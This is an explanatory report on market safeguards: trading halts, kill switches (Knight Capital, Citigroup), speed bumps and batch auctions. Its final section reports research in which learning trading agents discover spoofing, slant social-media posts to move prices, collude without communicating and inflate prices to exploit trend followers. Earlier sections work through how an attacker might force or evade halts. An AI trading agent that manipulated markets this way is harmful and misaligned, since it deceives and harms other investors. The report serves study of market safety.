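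The market-wide halts do not apply in extended hours, according to the trading firm Optiver's *5 things you should know about* market-wide circuit breakers. For single shares, the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) introduced a simpler version of Limit Up-Limit Down between 9 p.m. and 4 a.m. Each share's price band is fixed for the night and based on two prices, the official close and the last ordinary-sized trade by 7:45 p.m. The band runs from 20% below the lower price to 20% above the higher one. If a share closes at $100 and its last such trade is at $90, the band runs from $72 to $120.

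Reaching the edge of the band does not trigger a pause. The exchange that lists the share can choose to halt it, but the halt lasts until the overnight session ends at 4 a.m.

For shares that close at $1 or more, the band must extend at least $3 each way. That minimum exceeds 20% for any share below $15. A $5 share can therefore fall to $2 overnight, a loss of 60%, and a share at $3 or less has no effective lower limit. For leveraged funds, the exchanges multiply the band by the fund's leverage, so a fund that is designed to double a share's return can move 40%.

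Nasdaq's *Twenty-Seventh Amendment of the Plan to Address Extraordinary Market Volatility* (2026), the exchanges' joint proposal, acknowledged that the fixed bands could keep some prices from adjusting to news. The exchanges considered this acceptable in exchange for protection against absurd trades. They plan to replace the bands with something closer to the daytime system after collecting data.

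### Halts as a target

A trader might force a halt to delay a margin call, or to stop competitors from hedging while a related bet stays open elsewhere. *Optimal execution and speculation with trade signals* (2023) models a trader whose own order can trigger a halt by using up too much of the order book. Such a false halt is much easier to cause in a single share than in the whole market.

The market-wide rule is based on an index of 500 stocks, so a 20% fall in a company with a 5% weight would lower the index by only 1%. The MWCB Working Group considered using SPY or the E-mini as the trigger, but rejected both because a temporary imbalance of orders can move a single product. On 21 December 2020, for instance, a burst of orders pushed SPY from about $365 to $378.46 and back to $367.50 in less than a second. If SPY had been the trigger, a similar move downward from an already low price could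 have caused a false halt.

Fake orders alone cannot halt trading in a single share. Suppose a small company's share trades at $25, with a 10% band and buy orders for 5,000 shares between $25 and $22.50. An attacker has to sell those 5,000 shares, perhaps at an average of $23.75, which costs $6,250 if the shares are really worth $25. The attacker also has to leave an offer at $22.50 for 15 seconds, because cancelling it ends the limit state. During that time, anyone can buy at a discount of $2.50 a share. The attack is therefore expensive in a share that many traders watch, but much less expensive in one that few watch.

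An attacker may be able to trigger a halt more cheaply under the overnight rules. The listing exchange may halt a share when traders keep placing orders outside the band, and these orders cost almost nothing because they cannot trade. A false halt early in the session would last for hours. The halt is not automatic, so the attacker would still have to fool the exchange's staff.

Staying below the threshold is easier. Suppose an attacker pushes a large company's share down by 1% a minute. If trades are evenly spread, the average price over five minutes is about 2.5% above the current price. The system updates the reference price only after 30 seconds and when the average has moved by at least 1%, which adds at most about 1.5% to the gap between the reference price and the current price. The gap is therefore at most about 4%, inside the 5% band, and the share could lose 26% in half an hour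 without a pause. However, a slow fall gives buyers time to step in and is less likely than a sudden one to set off a cascade of stop-loss orders.

Most spoofing involves far smaller price moves. The Norwegian trader in Eidesvik Offshore moved the lowest ask by about 1%, so a halt at 5 or 10% would not have protected the other traders. Protection is also weaker at the end of the day, because the 7% and 13% halts no longer apply and large companies' price bands double. Leveraged funds place their predictable orders around the same time.

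During a halt, an attacker can also trade in any market that is still open. In March 2020, CME staff learned of each halt on a conference call and then stopped futures trading by hand, which took about a minute. Traders exchanged about 4,400 contracts during those delays. Options exchanges later cancelled about 5,000 trades made after the halts, but the CME let the futures trades stand.

Since October 2020 the CME has reopened share-index futures five minutes before the stock market after a trading halt, to give share traders a price that should help them judge what shares are worth. This also gives a manipulator five minutes to influence that price while shares cannot trade, although the E-mini is normally one of the hardest markets to move.

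## Kill switches: Knight Capital 2012 and Citigroup 2022

Unlike a trading halt, a kill switch stops only one firm, and someone has to notice a problem before using it. Knight Capital took about 45 minutes to stop a faulty program in 2012, and Citigroup took almost 14 minutes to cancel a mistyped order in 2022. Neither incident was an attack, but if an outsider tricked a firm's program into trading wildly, the firm would have to stop it in the same way, probably with less idea of the cause.

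### Knight Capital's old code

Knight was a broker that accounted for about 10% of trading in American listed shares. Its SMARS router was a program that split large "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders for the exchanges. In *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the SEC found that the fault behind Knight's trading failure on the morning of 1 August 2012 went back nine years.

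In 2003 Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left the code on its servers. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop sending child orders once the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the router, which left Power Peg unable to stop by itself, and did not retest the function.

In July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange scheme for small investors' orders. It reused the marker that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician left the new code off one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. When the scheme began on 1 August, orders with that marker started Power Peg on the eighth server.

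From about 8:01 a.m., an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled". These could have served as a warning, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

After trading opened at 9:30, senior staff saw a large position building in one of Knight's accounts. The account had a $2 million limit, but the firm had not connected it to the router. The monitoring screen did not show the limit or raise an alarm, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also collected positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly trace them.

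Knight's technology team tried to repair the router while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. Those servers still held the old code, so further orders started Power Peg there too. Knight had no written guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system.

In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in 74 others. In 37 of these stocks, the price moved by more than 10% and Knight accounted for over half of the trading.

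Knight lost more than $460 million. Its purchases and sales were nearly equal, so a general rise or fall in the market would not have cost it much. Most of the loss probably came from its own trading, which pushed up the prices of the stocks it bought and pushed down the prices of those it sold. The SEC (2013) also imposed a $12 million penalty.

In October 2011, one of Knight's trading desks had mistakenly used test data to quote prices, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not consider whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders.

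### Citigroup's mistyped basket

On the morning of 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London-based brokerage wanted to sell $58 million of European shares. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the trader typed 58 million into the field for units of a share index instead of the field for dollars. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the order came to $444 billion.

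The trader checked another field, which normally showed the units multiplied by the index price. But the price feed was down, so the software used −1 as the price and the field showed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected.

A window then opened with 711 warnings, 18 of them visible without scrolling. Sixty-five were hard blocks, which a trader cannot override, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks. The rest were soft blocks, and the trader overrode them all with one click. One soft block was meant to show the total value of the basket, but without the price feed it showed only that the total was unavailable. A last window showed the total value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

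| What happened to the orders | Number | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Trader entered | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks stopped | 58 | $248 billion |
| Trading program did not accept | 7 | $7 billion |
| Trading program suspended after they began to trade | 242 | $163 billion |
| Remained active until the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |

Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares, including some from orders that its trading program later suspended. That is less than 1% of the $189 billion that the program accepted. The program was set to spread its sales over the whole day, as large sellers often do to get a better price. This schedule limited the damage, though it was not meant to catch mistakes.

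A hard block on the total value of a basket would have stopped the entire basket. Citigroup had installed one for its New York desk in 2013, set at $4 billion by the time of the error, but had never installed one for its European desk. Another control suspended an order if the share's price had moved 15% since the order arrived. Staff had raised that threshold from 5% in March 2020 because the pandemic had made prices more volatile. Nobody reviewed the threshold afterwards, and on 2 May the control suspended only eight orders.

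The usual monitoring team was on leave, and its stand-ins did not act on 284 alerts about unusually large orders. When the market fell, the stand-ins called the bank's trading desks and searched the newswires to find out why. Another team's software had filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. That team emailed the stand-ins at 9:31, 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order.

The trader discovered the mistake at 9:07, after seeing a large and growing negative position that should have been positive. It took several attempts to cancel the order, and the last one succeeded at 9:10:30.

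An index of European shares outside Britain fell to just over 4% below its previous close within five minutes of the first sales, and the dip lasted only a few minutes. The FCA noted that the fall coincided with the sales but did not estimate how much of the fall the sales caused. Citigroup lost $48 million, or 3.4% of the value of the shares it sold, about what one would expect if it sold during the dip and had to buy back after prices recovered. In 2024 the FCA fined Citigroup £27.8 million and the PRA fined it another £33.9 million.

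### What American and European rules require

The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, often called the market access rule, in November 2010 and published it in the Federal Register as *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010). It covers brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange. They must check each order before sending it and reject any that would exceed a customer's credit limit or the firm's own capital limit. They must also reject orders that look like mistakes because of their price or size, or because they repeat earlier orders.

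SEC staff explained in *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) that these checks must be automatic if any electronic system handles the order. The broker, not the customer, must control the limits, but it can set the amounts using reasonable business judgment.

The rule had applied to Knight for about a year before the accident, and Knight had concluded that it complied. Its review mostly confirmed that existing controls worked as intended, and did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned after orders had passed those controls.

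The European Union has a more detailed rule, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), known as RTS 6. It requires automatic limits on the price, value and size of orders and on the number of messages a firm sends. A firm must also count how often a trading strategy repeats and, after a set number of repetitions, automatically disable it until a designated employee turns it back on. A counter like this on Knight's router could have stopped Power Peg early. Monitoring systems must raise alerts within five seconds.

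RTS 6 also requires a kill switch, which it calls "kill functionality". A firm must be able to cancel any or all of its open orders immediately, on every exchange it uses. It must know which program, trader or client is behind each order, since otherwise it could only cancel everything. *Kill functionality* (2017), by the EU's markets regulator ESMA, explains that a single decision must be enough to withdraw all of a firm's orders, though the firm does not need a single button to do it.

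A firm's own kill switch may fail along with the rest of its systems, so the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires exchanges to have one too. A firm that is technically unable to cancel its orders can ask the exchange to cancel them.

### Automatic limits and manual switches

A manual kill switch works only as fast as people notice a problem, decide what to do and act. Knight's staff noticed the growing position when the market opened, then spent most of the 45 minutes looking for the cause. They needed permission to stop the router without first understanding the fault. At Citigroup, about ten of the 14 minutes passed before the trader noticed anything, so a faster switch would have saved at most the last three and a half minutes.

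An automatic limit avoids most of this delay. Knight's unwanted positions totaled $6.65 billion, or about $148 million per minute of trading. If Knight had connected the account's $2 million limit to the router, trading at that average pace would have triggered the limit in less than a second.

Citigroup had already struggled to stop a program in May 2021. A bug had disabled the check for duplicate orders, and the program began sending about 600 orders a second for a single share. The exchange noticed at 2:27 p.m., but Citigroup's technicians first sought approval from a trading desk and did not finish cancelling until 2:45. By then the program had created 1,066,493 orders. At 600 a second, that would take about half an hour, so the program had probably been running for more than ten minutes before the exchange noticed.

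Strict automatic limits will also sometimes stop good trades, which gives traders a reason to raise limits or override warnings. In the 14 months to February 2021, Citigroup's traders changed the maximum size in one quoting system about 985 times without the required approval, although only 31 of the changes were increases. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the American brokerage industry's own regulator, lists firms that set unreasonable limits or did not reverse temporary changes. It recommends that a supervisor review the reasons whenever staff release an order that a soft block has stopped.

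An attacker could also exploit a strict limit. If a rival's program suspends its order after a 5% price move, the attacker could remove the rival from the market by pushing the price of a thinly traded share that far. A limit on total order size is harder to abuse this way, and the FCA noted that it also offers some protection against deliberate misuse of the order system.

Neither kind of control does much to prevent small, repeated losses. Larsen and Veiby took a few thousand kroner at a time from Timber Hill through ordinary-sized trades. Timber Hill could have caught them by adding up its losses in each share over weeks, but a limit meant for runaway orders would have had to be impractically low to stop them.

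### Blocking, cancelling and selling

A kill switch has to block new orders as well as cancel old ones. Suppose a market maker's program has an order in the book to buy 300 shares at $100.00, and the firm blocks new orders without cancelling that one. If bad news then lowers the share's value to $99.70, somebody can still sell to the firm at $100.00, and the firm loses $90. If the firm only cancels the old order, a faulty program may replace it within milliseconds. Stopping the orders at their source helps, as Citigroup's technicians did in 2021 when they cancelled the parent order behind the million child orders.

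Cancelling an order does not undo completed trades. When Knight's router stopped, the firm still held billions of dollars in unwanted positions. An average move of 1% against these positions would have cost another $66.5 million. But closing them immediately would have meant more rushed trading in the same stocks, some of which had already moved by more than 10%.

A switch that automatically sells whatever a program has bought works like a very large stop-loss order. If several firms used one, each firm's sales could trigger the next firm's switch. So it is usually safer to stop the program first and let people decide how to close the position, although waiting is risky if prices keep falling. RTS 6 does not prescribe either approach, but it requires firms to plan how they will manage open positions and to be able to shut down their programs without disrupting the market.

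Stopping trading can also leave a trade half finished. If a firm has bought a fund but not yet sold the shares the fund owns, it is left with an unintended bet on the market.

### When many firms stop at once

A kill switch controls one firm, and its owner has little reason to consider what happens if other firms stop at the same time.

The loop gain *g* shows roughly how much this matters. Suppose a share *w* of the waiting buy orders disappears and the price impact of each sale rises in proportion, to 1 / (1 − *w*) times its earlier level. If the remaining programs sell as much as before for each unit of fall, the gain becomes

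*g* / (1 − *w*).

The gain reaches 1, the point at which a cascade no longer dies out by itself, when the share of buy orders withdrawn, *w*, equals 1 − *g*, where *g* is the starting gain. If *g* is 0.8 and one market maker with 5% of the buy orders leaves, the gain rises only to 0.84. If four such firms leave together, the gain reaches 1, even though each firm may have acted sensibly given what it knew.

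On 6 May 2010, many market makers' programs similarly paused after extreme price moves. An attacker who worked out when such programs switch off could try to push the price to that point, so that their withdrawal would move it further. Similar thresholds at different firms would make this easier.

ESMA suggests "adequate and gradual procedures" to reduce the risk of disorder when a firm withdraws its orders. This is sensible when the firm's program is working properly but the market has become dangerous. A firm whose program is malfunctioning needs to stop trading immediately because its position can grow quickly, as Knight's did, by more than $2 million a second. Gradual procedures also don't limit how many firms withdraw at the same time, and only a market-wide measure, such as a trading halt, can deal with that problem.

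### Controls on AI models in 2026

It is harder to find out whether firms have such controls for their AI models. Wolters Kluwer (2026), which sells compliance software, asked 230 banking professionals in which area of AI risk their bank was least prepared. American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* explains this question below its headline. About 34% chose kill switches and 38% chose reporting failures to regulators. The widely repeated claim that 72% of American banks lack kill switches or procedures for reporting AI failures comes from adding these two percentages.

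A respondent whose bank has a weak kill switch might have chosen the first answer, and one whose bank has none might have chosen the second. So the survey shows that many bankers worry about switching off their models, but not how many banks can't switch them off. It also covers uses of AI in banking besides trading, such as fraud detection.

In Grant Thornton's survey of 950 executives, those at banks were the most likely of any industry to call their AI controls untested (*2026 AI Impact Survey Report*, 2026). An untested switch may well fail when someone needs it. In 2018, Citigroup's auditors had warned that problems with its electronic trading could prevent it from properly monitoring whether a kill switch had been activated.

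*Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) examined 15 academic designs for trading agents built on language models and found none that described a way to halt trading without waiting for the model to respond. Seven had public code, and none of that code enforced a loss or position limit outside the model. In the paper's simulated market, automatic halts outside the model prevented the crashes that a fake headline otherwise caused.

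These are research designs, and none of the public code can send orders to an exchange. Someone who used one to trade American shares would normally go through a broker, whose automatic checks under Rule 15c3-5 would apply to the agent's orders as they do to any others. But the broker's credit limit mainly protects the broker. An agent that sells a customer's entire holding because of a fake headline may stay well within that limit, so the customer needs a separate limit.

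## Speed bumps and batch auctions: the IEX exchange and its rivals

Exchanges' speed bumps usually delay orders by a few thousandths of a second or less. The best-known one, at the American stock exchange IEX, protects certain orders from faster traders but does little against spoofing or a cascade of selling. Batch auctions, which collect orders and trade them together, could make some spoofing riskier. Either mechanism would have to delay trading for seconds or minutes to bring new buyers into a falling market.

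### A race in microseconds

The same shares trade on many exchanges. When the price moves on one exchange, offers on the others are briefly out of date, and fast traders race to accept them before the traders who posted them can cancel. Economists call this latency arbitrage.

Suppose a market maker offers 300 shares at $100.06 on exchange B, and the bid on exchange A jumps to $100.16. The times below are invented and measured in microseconds (millionths of a second) from the jump.

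| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The bid on exchange A jumps to $100.16 |
| 150 | The new price reaches both traders' computers near exchange B |
| 152 | The fast trader's program sends an order to buy at $100.06 |
| 158 | The market maker's program sends a cancellation |
| 160 | The order to buy arrives and trades |
| 166 | The cancellation arrives, too late |

The fast trader can resell the shares on exchange A for a profit of $30 before fees. The market maker reacted to the same public price six microseconds too late, but nobody misled it.

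Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, studied races between trading firms using nine weeks of messages to the London Stock Exchange in 2015. Unlike ordinary market data, these records include failed attempts to trade or cancel, so they show who lost each race. An average FTSE 100 share had 537 races a day, about one a minute, and the average race was worth about £2. Races made up about 22% of trading volume. The winner most often led by 5 to 10 microseconds, and six firms won 82% of races.

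Market makers have to recover these losses through wider spreads. Race profits equalled 0.0053% of the value traded outside races, or 53 pence per £10,000. Investors paid an average spread of just over 0.03%, so ending the races would reduce the spread by about 17%. The paper estimates the sums at stake in stock markets worldwide at around $5 billion a year. Budish had already proposed batch auctions as a remedy, so he had a reason to want a large figure, but the count of races comes from the exchange's own records. The 17% is less certain because it assumes that market makers would pass on the whole saving.

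### Which orders IEX delays

Orders and cancellations sent to IEX enter through a connection point in Secaucus, New Jersey, then pass through about 38 miles of coiled optical fibre to the exchange's computers in Weehawken. The trip takes 350 microseconds in all. Replies to traders take the same route back, but price data from other exchanges reach IEX's computers without going through the coil.

This gives IEX time to update pegged orders, which follow the market instead of having a fixed price. A hidden pegged order might offer shares at the midpoint between the best bid and the best ask on all exchanges. When the midpoint rises, IEX's computers need a moment to recalculate the order's price, and a fast trader could otherwise buy at the old one. If the recalculation in the example is finished at 250 microseconds, the events happen at these times:

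| Event | Without the delay | With the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Fast trader's order to buy arrives | 160 | 510 |
| Market maker's cancellation arrives | 166 | 516 |
| IEX has repriced the pegged order | 250 | 250 |

The delay lets the exchange reprice the pegged order long before the fast trader's order arrives. It does not protect the market maker's ordinary offer at $100.06, because it applies equally to the order to buy and the cancellation. In its 2016 decision approving IEX as an exchange, *In the Matter of the Application of Investors' Exchange, LLC*, the SEC acknowledged that the race between the two moves to the connection point.

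The delay on outgoing messages helps investors who trade on several exchanges. An investor can buy on IEX and then reach the other exchanges before fast traders see the first purchase on IEX's data feed.

### The fight over approval

The SEC received 474 comments on the application and approved it on 17 June 2016. Critics, including the New York Stock Exchange, Nasdaq and the trading firms Citadel and Hudson River, objected that IEX would reprice hidden pegged orders without delay, while a trader with a displayed offer had to go through the coil to change it. This could encourage traders to hide their orders, although other traders rely on displayed orders to judge what a share is worth.

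The SEC replied to critics that anyone could use pegged orders and that nobody could pay to skip the delay. IEX also let displayed orders trade ahead of hidden ones at the same price. Still, the critics' concern was reasonable, because displayed orders had accounted for only 8.76% of the volume on IEX's earlier trading platform.

Critics also worried that offers would disappear while orders were in the coil. One critic estimated that repricing pegged orders could cost other traders $400 million a year, counting only trading on Nasdaq. The broker Themis replied that the critic had blamed the delay for every brief price change after a trade. IEX originally planned to let its own routing service, which forwards orders to other exchanges, skip the coil. After complaints about unfair competition, it added a second delay to put the service on the same footing as outside brokers.

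### TSX Alpha's selective delay

In September 2015 the Canadian exchange TSX Alpha introduced a random delay of 1,000 to 3,000 microseconds. It exempted orders above a minimum size that would wait in the book instead of trading immediately, and market makers could also cancel such orders without the delay. In the example, the fast trader's order would arrive between 1,160 and 3,160 microseconds after the jump, and the market maker's cancellation would still arrive at 166.

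This protects market makers from fast traders, but it also lets them back out of trades with ordinary investors. Suppose an investor wants 900 shares and sends orders for 300 to Alpha and two other exchanges. The orders on the other two exchanges trade immediately. The market makers on Alpha notice those trades and withdraw their offers while the third order is still waiting. Markets Media reported this criticism from Sean Foley, a finance researcher at Sydney University.

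*The Value of a Millisecond* (Chen, Foley and colleagues, 2017) found that Alpha's delay increased fast market makers' profits on the exchange but harmed other market makers and overall market quality. The Bank of Canada's *Speed Segmentation on Exchanges* (2018) found no evidence that Alpha's redesign affected trading costs across the market. Alpha changed its fees when it introduced the delay, which makes the delay's effect hard to isolate, as *Do speed bumps curb low-latency trading?* (2019) notes. TSX has since changed the random delay.

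Chen and Foley supported IEX's application despite their criticism of Alpha. Nasdaq opposed IEX, although it had proposed a selective delay for its Philadelphia exchange in 2012. That plan would have delayed incoming orders that would trade immediately by five milliseconds, but not orders that added new offers. Nasdaq later withdrew it.

### How a batch auction ends the race

Most exchanges process orders one at a time, so one order always comes first, even if only by a microsecond. In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) proposed collecting orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then trading them all at a single price. In an earlier version (2013), they suggested a one-second interval and sealed orders, which other traders cannot see before the auction.

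With a tenth of a second between auctions, the market maker in the example would nearly always have time to cancel. A six-microsecond lead would matter only if the news arrived in a particular six-microsecond window before the auction, which would happen about one time in 17,000.

If the market maker misses the news altogether, the fast traders have to outbid one another:

| Order | Shares | Price limit |
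|---|---|---|
| Market maker sells | 300 | $100.06 or more |
| Trader A buys | 300 | $100.15 or less |
| Trader B buys | 300 | $100.14 or less |
| Trader C buys | 300 | $100.12 or less |

At $100.14, traders A and B together want 600 shares, but only 300 are for sale. At $100.15, only trader A still wants to buy, so the auction settles there. The market maker receives nine cents a share more than in the race, and trader A's profit falls from $30 to $3.

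According to *Minimalist Market Design* (2024), major exchanges have not adopted batch auctions, although some have tested related ideas. A study of data from Germany's electricity market, described in *Clearing time randomization and transaction fees for auction market design* (2024), found that batch auctions would reduce the volume traded but make prices less noisy and trading cheaper.

### What delays do to a spoofer

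On IEX, a spoofer would learn 350 microseconds late that the small, genuine order had traded, and the cancellation of the fake orders would take another 350 microseconds to arrive. This would expose the fake orders for an extra 0.7 milliseconds. The delay would have been a modest extra risk for Coscia, whose large orders lasted only milliseconds, and would hardly have mattered to Sarao, who left orders in the book for hours.

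Pegged orders may even help a spoofer, since a fake order that changes the best price on another exchange also changes the price of orders pegged to it. One type of pegged order on IEX stops trading at the midpoint when a formula indicates that the price is about to move against the order. IEX publishes the formula in its rules, so a rival who wants to trade first could, in principle, try to trigger it with orders on other exchanges.

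Batch auctions change more for a spoofer. Liu, Polukarov and colleagues (2022), in *The Spoofing Resistance of Frequent Call Markets*, simulated markets in which one trader placed fake orders to buy 200 units, one price step below the best bid. The other traders' orders were for one unit each, and some of these traders used recent market data to set their prices. The results for a volatile market with 200 traders were:

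| Result | Continuous trading | Batch auctions |
|---|---|---|
| Average trader's gain, no spoofer | 6,420 | 6,417 |
| Other traders' average gain, with a spoofer | 6,049 | 6,739 |
| Spoofer's gain | 6,664 | −20,796 |
| Fake units that traded | 3 | 1,457 |
| Share of possible gains achieved, no spoofer | 68% | 77% |
| Share of possible gains achieved, with a spoofer | 50% | 60% |

The spoofer lost heavily in the auctions because it could not update its orders before they traded. Ending the auctions at random times increased its loss to 22,267. A spoofer that reacted slowly also lost money under continuous trading. In calmer markets, the spoofer gained only about 1% more than the other traders, even under continuous trading.

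These results probably overstate the protection, because the simulated spoofer kept using a method suited to continuous trading. Sarao kept his orders several steps from the best price, and such orders would also be unlikely to trade in a batch auction. Coscia's method would have become riskier if orders were sealed, because a fake order would have to stay in for at least one auction before other traders could react to it.

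A minimum resting time, which forbids traders to cancel an order for a set period, would also leave fake orders open to being filled for longer. But honest market makers would be unable to withdraw stale offers during that period, so they would have good reason to widen their spreads.

### Slowing a cascade

A delay slows a cascade of selling but does not by itself change the loop gain, which is the size of each fall relative to the one before. With a gain of 0.9, a first fall of 1% grows to a total of 8.8% after 20 falls. If each round of selling takes 10 milliseconds, the 20 rounds take 0.2 seconds. IEX's delay in both directions would extend this to 0.214 seconds, and one auction per round, every tenth of a second, would extend it to two seconds. The price still falls 8.8% unless new buyers arrive in that time, and people can hardly assess a crash in two seconds.

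A longer auction gives slower buyers time to place orders, as a trading halt does. *Market Microstructure Design and Flash Crashes* compared several remedies after a simulated crash. Switching to auctions restored the order book and the price better than a minimum resting time or a complete halt. However, the simulated orders arrived at random, so the simulation cannot show whether frightened buyers would stay away.

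The London Stock Exchange holds a five-minute auction when a share's price falls sharply. A study by Britain's financial regulator, summarised in Markets Media's *FCA: Analysis Of Circuit Breakers in the UK* (2017), found that trading volume and volatility rose significantly just before these auctions began. The auctions therefore give traders time to reassess after the most hectic trading, but the finding does not show that they cause a recovery. They may also create a magnet effect, in which traders rush to trade before a halt and push the price towards the level that triggers it.

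Even a long delay may not stop a flash crash if too few people want to buy. *Minimum resting times vs. call markets and circuit breakers*, a review for the British government, cites the conclusion that slowing trade does not correct the imbalance between buyers and sellers that causes such a crash. Traders may also respond to delays by withdrawing their offers or moving to faster exchanges, so exchanges would need to coordinate any delays.

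### The rule that protects IEX's prices

In September 2025 the SEC approved rules for a new options market run by IEX (*Self-Regulatory Organizations; Investors Exchange LLC; Order Approving a Proposed Rule Change*). IEX's share trading, however, may soon lose the legal advantage it gets from Rule 611, the trade-through rule. This rule generally forbids an exchange to trade at a worse price than the best one displayed on another exchange. When it approved IEX, the SEC (2016) decided that other exchanges must also honour prices that traders can reach only after a small delay.

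In June 2026 the SEC proposed to abolish the trade-through rule, which its chairman Paul Atkins called "a grave misstep", according to Law360's *SEC Proposes Rescinding Trade-Through Rule*. Gayed (2026) reported in *The SEC Wants to Drop the Rule Behind 17 Stock Exchanges* that an SEC official said in October the repeal would probably happen in the first quarter of 2027. Other exchanges could then ignore IEX's displayed prices, and IEX would have to persuade brokers that its delay is worthwhile.

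Abolishing the rule might also make batch auctions easier to introduce. In *Implementation Details for Frequent Batch Auctions*, Budish, Cramton and Shim had to modify their design to fit the current rules, which assume that the same share trades on several exchanges.

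## Trading agents that learn to manipulate

Coscia told a programmer to build a decoy, and Larsen and Veiby worked out Timber Hill's rule themselves. A program that learns from its own profits and losses could find similar tricks without anyone suggesting them, and several have done so in simulations. Outsiders can't easily tell whether this has happened in a real market, because they don't know which firms use which learning methods.

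### How a program learns to trade

In reinforcement learning, a program tries an action, receives a reward (here, trading profit) and gradually favours the actions that have paid best. Goldstein, in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, a talk published by the European Central Bank, describes a common version called Q-learning. The program keeps a table with an estimated payoff for every combination of a situation and an action. After each trade it updates one entry:

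new estimate = (1 − *α*) × old estimate + *α* × (reward + *γ* × best estimate in the next situation).

The constant *α* sets the weight of the latest experience, and *γ* sets how much later rewards count. Suppose the estimate for placing a large buy order in a quiet market is $10, and the latest attempt brought in $20 in all. If *α* is 0.1, the estimate rises to $11. The program usually picks the action with the highest estimate but sometimes tries another at random, less often as training goes on. If placing an order and then cancelling it happens to earn money, the estimate for doing so rises in the same way.

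Researchers have trained manipulative traders for several years. Wang and Wellman (2020) modelled a manipulator and a detector that adapt to each other. Shearer and co-authors (2022) studied the manipulation of a benchmark, a published price on which other contracts depend. According to Nandi and colleagues, Byrd (2022) trained a profit-seeking trader that discovered spoofing and a second program that recognised and discouraged it. Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas (2023) studied how learning algorithms manipulate order books. In *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (2025), Byrd gave a trading agent control of a language model that could post to a social media feed read by other traders. The agent learned to raise its profit by slanting the posts.

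Some simulated manipulators act as they do only because they are rewarded for it. Zheng (2026), in *Agentic AI in Automated Markets*, trained a "manipulator" on hourly cryptocurrency prices and found that its periods of stress were rare but long. According to Aldridge (2026), in *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets*, its reward included a bonus for changing position often. Because the agent was designed to play this role, its behavior provides little evidence of what a program seeking only profit would do.

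### Collusion without an agreement

Programs can also learn to compete less aggressively with one another. Suppose two speculators know that a share priced at $100 is worth $104. Each 100 shares they buy raises the price by $1, and both pay the final price.

| | A buys | B buys | Price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 133 | 133 | $102.66 | $178 | $178 |
| Both hold back | 100 | 100 | $102.00 | $200 | $200 |
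| A cheats | 150 | 100 | $102.50 | $225 | $150 |

Two informed speculators both do better if they hold back, but each is tempted to cheat. Human traders would normally need an agreement to resist that temptation. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) replaced the informed speculators in a simulated market with Q-learning programs. Without communicating, the programs sustained higher profits than competition would allow.

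The programs learned to collude in two ways. The first works in a market with little random trading, where the programs can tell from the price whether one of them has bought too much. They learned that when one pushed the price past a certain level, the others traded aggressively for a while. In the example, A gains $25 by cheating once, then loses $22 in each round of competition that follows, so A loses money overall if the punishment lasts two rounds.

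When there is a lot of random trading, a program can't reliably tell from the price what the others did, so this kind of punishment stops working. But aggressive trades then often lose money by bad luck. The program lowers its estimate of what such trades earn and may never try them again, even though they would have been profitable on average. Goldstein calls this "artificial stupidity" and told Fortune (2025) that the resulting caution is good for the programs in the long run. At medium levels of randomness, neither mechanism worked and the programs competed.

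Collusion of this kind makes prices less informative and the market less liquid, but no program sends another a misleading signal. The next step was to add traders that the speculators could exploit.

### Inflating a price for trend followers

*Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2026) models a market with three main groups. Trend followers buy after the price rises and sell after it falls. Arbitrageurs bet, within limits, that prices will return to what the asset is worth. A few large speculators have good information about that value.

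Here is an invented example of what the speculators can do. A share is worth $100, and every 100 shares bought or sold move the price by $1. Trend followers buy 100 shares for each dollar the price rose the day before. Everyone trades at the average of the day's opening and closing prices.

| Day | Speculators | Trend followers | Arbitrageurs | Closing price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Buy 200 | – | – | $102 |
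| 2 | – | Buy 200 | – | $104 |
| 3 | Sell 200 | Buy 200 | – | $104 |
| 4 | – | – | Sell 400 | $100 |

The speculators buy at $101 and sell at $104, gaining $600. The trend followers pay $41,400 for shares worth $40,000 and lose $1,400, and the arbitrageurs collect the remaining $800. The same plan would earn the speculators $250 if the trend followers bought half as many shares for each dollar the price rose, and nothing if there were no trend followers.

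The plan looks bad on day 1, since the speculators pay $101 for something worth $100. Goldstein calls the simpler Q-learning programs "reactive" because they only respond to past outcomes. The planning programs have extra structure that helps them anticipate how today's trade will change the situation they face later. In the simulations, when the asset's value really rose, the planning programs bought together until the price overshot, then sold together. They can also exaggerate a fall in the same way. The reactive programs did not do this.

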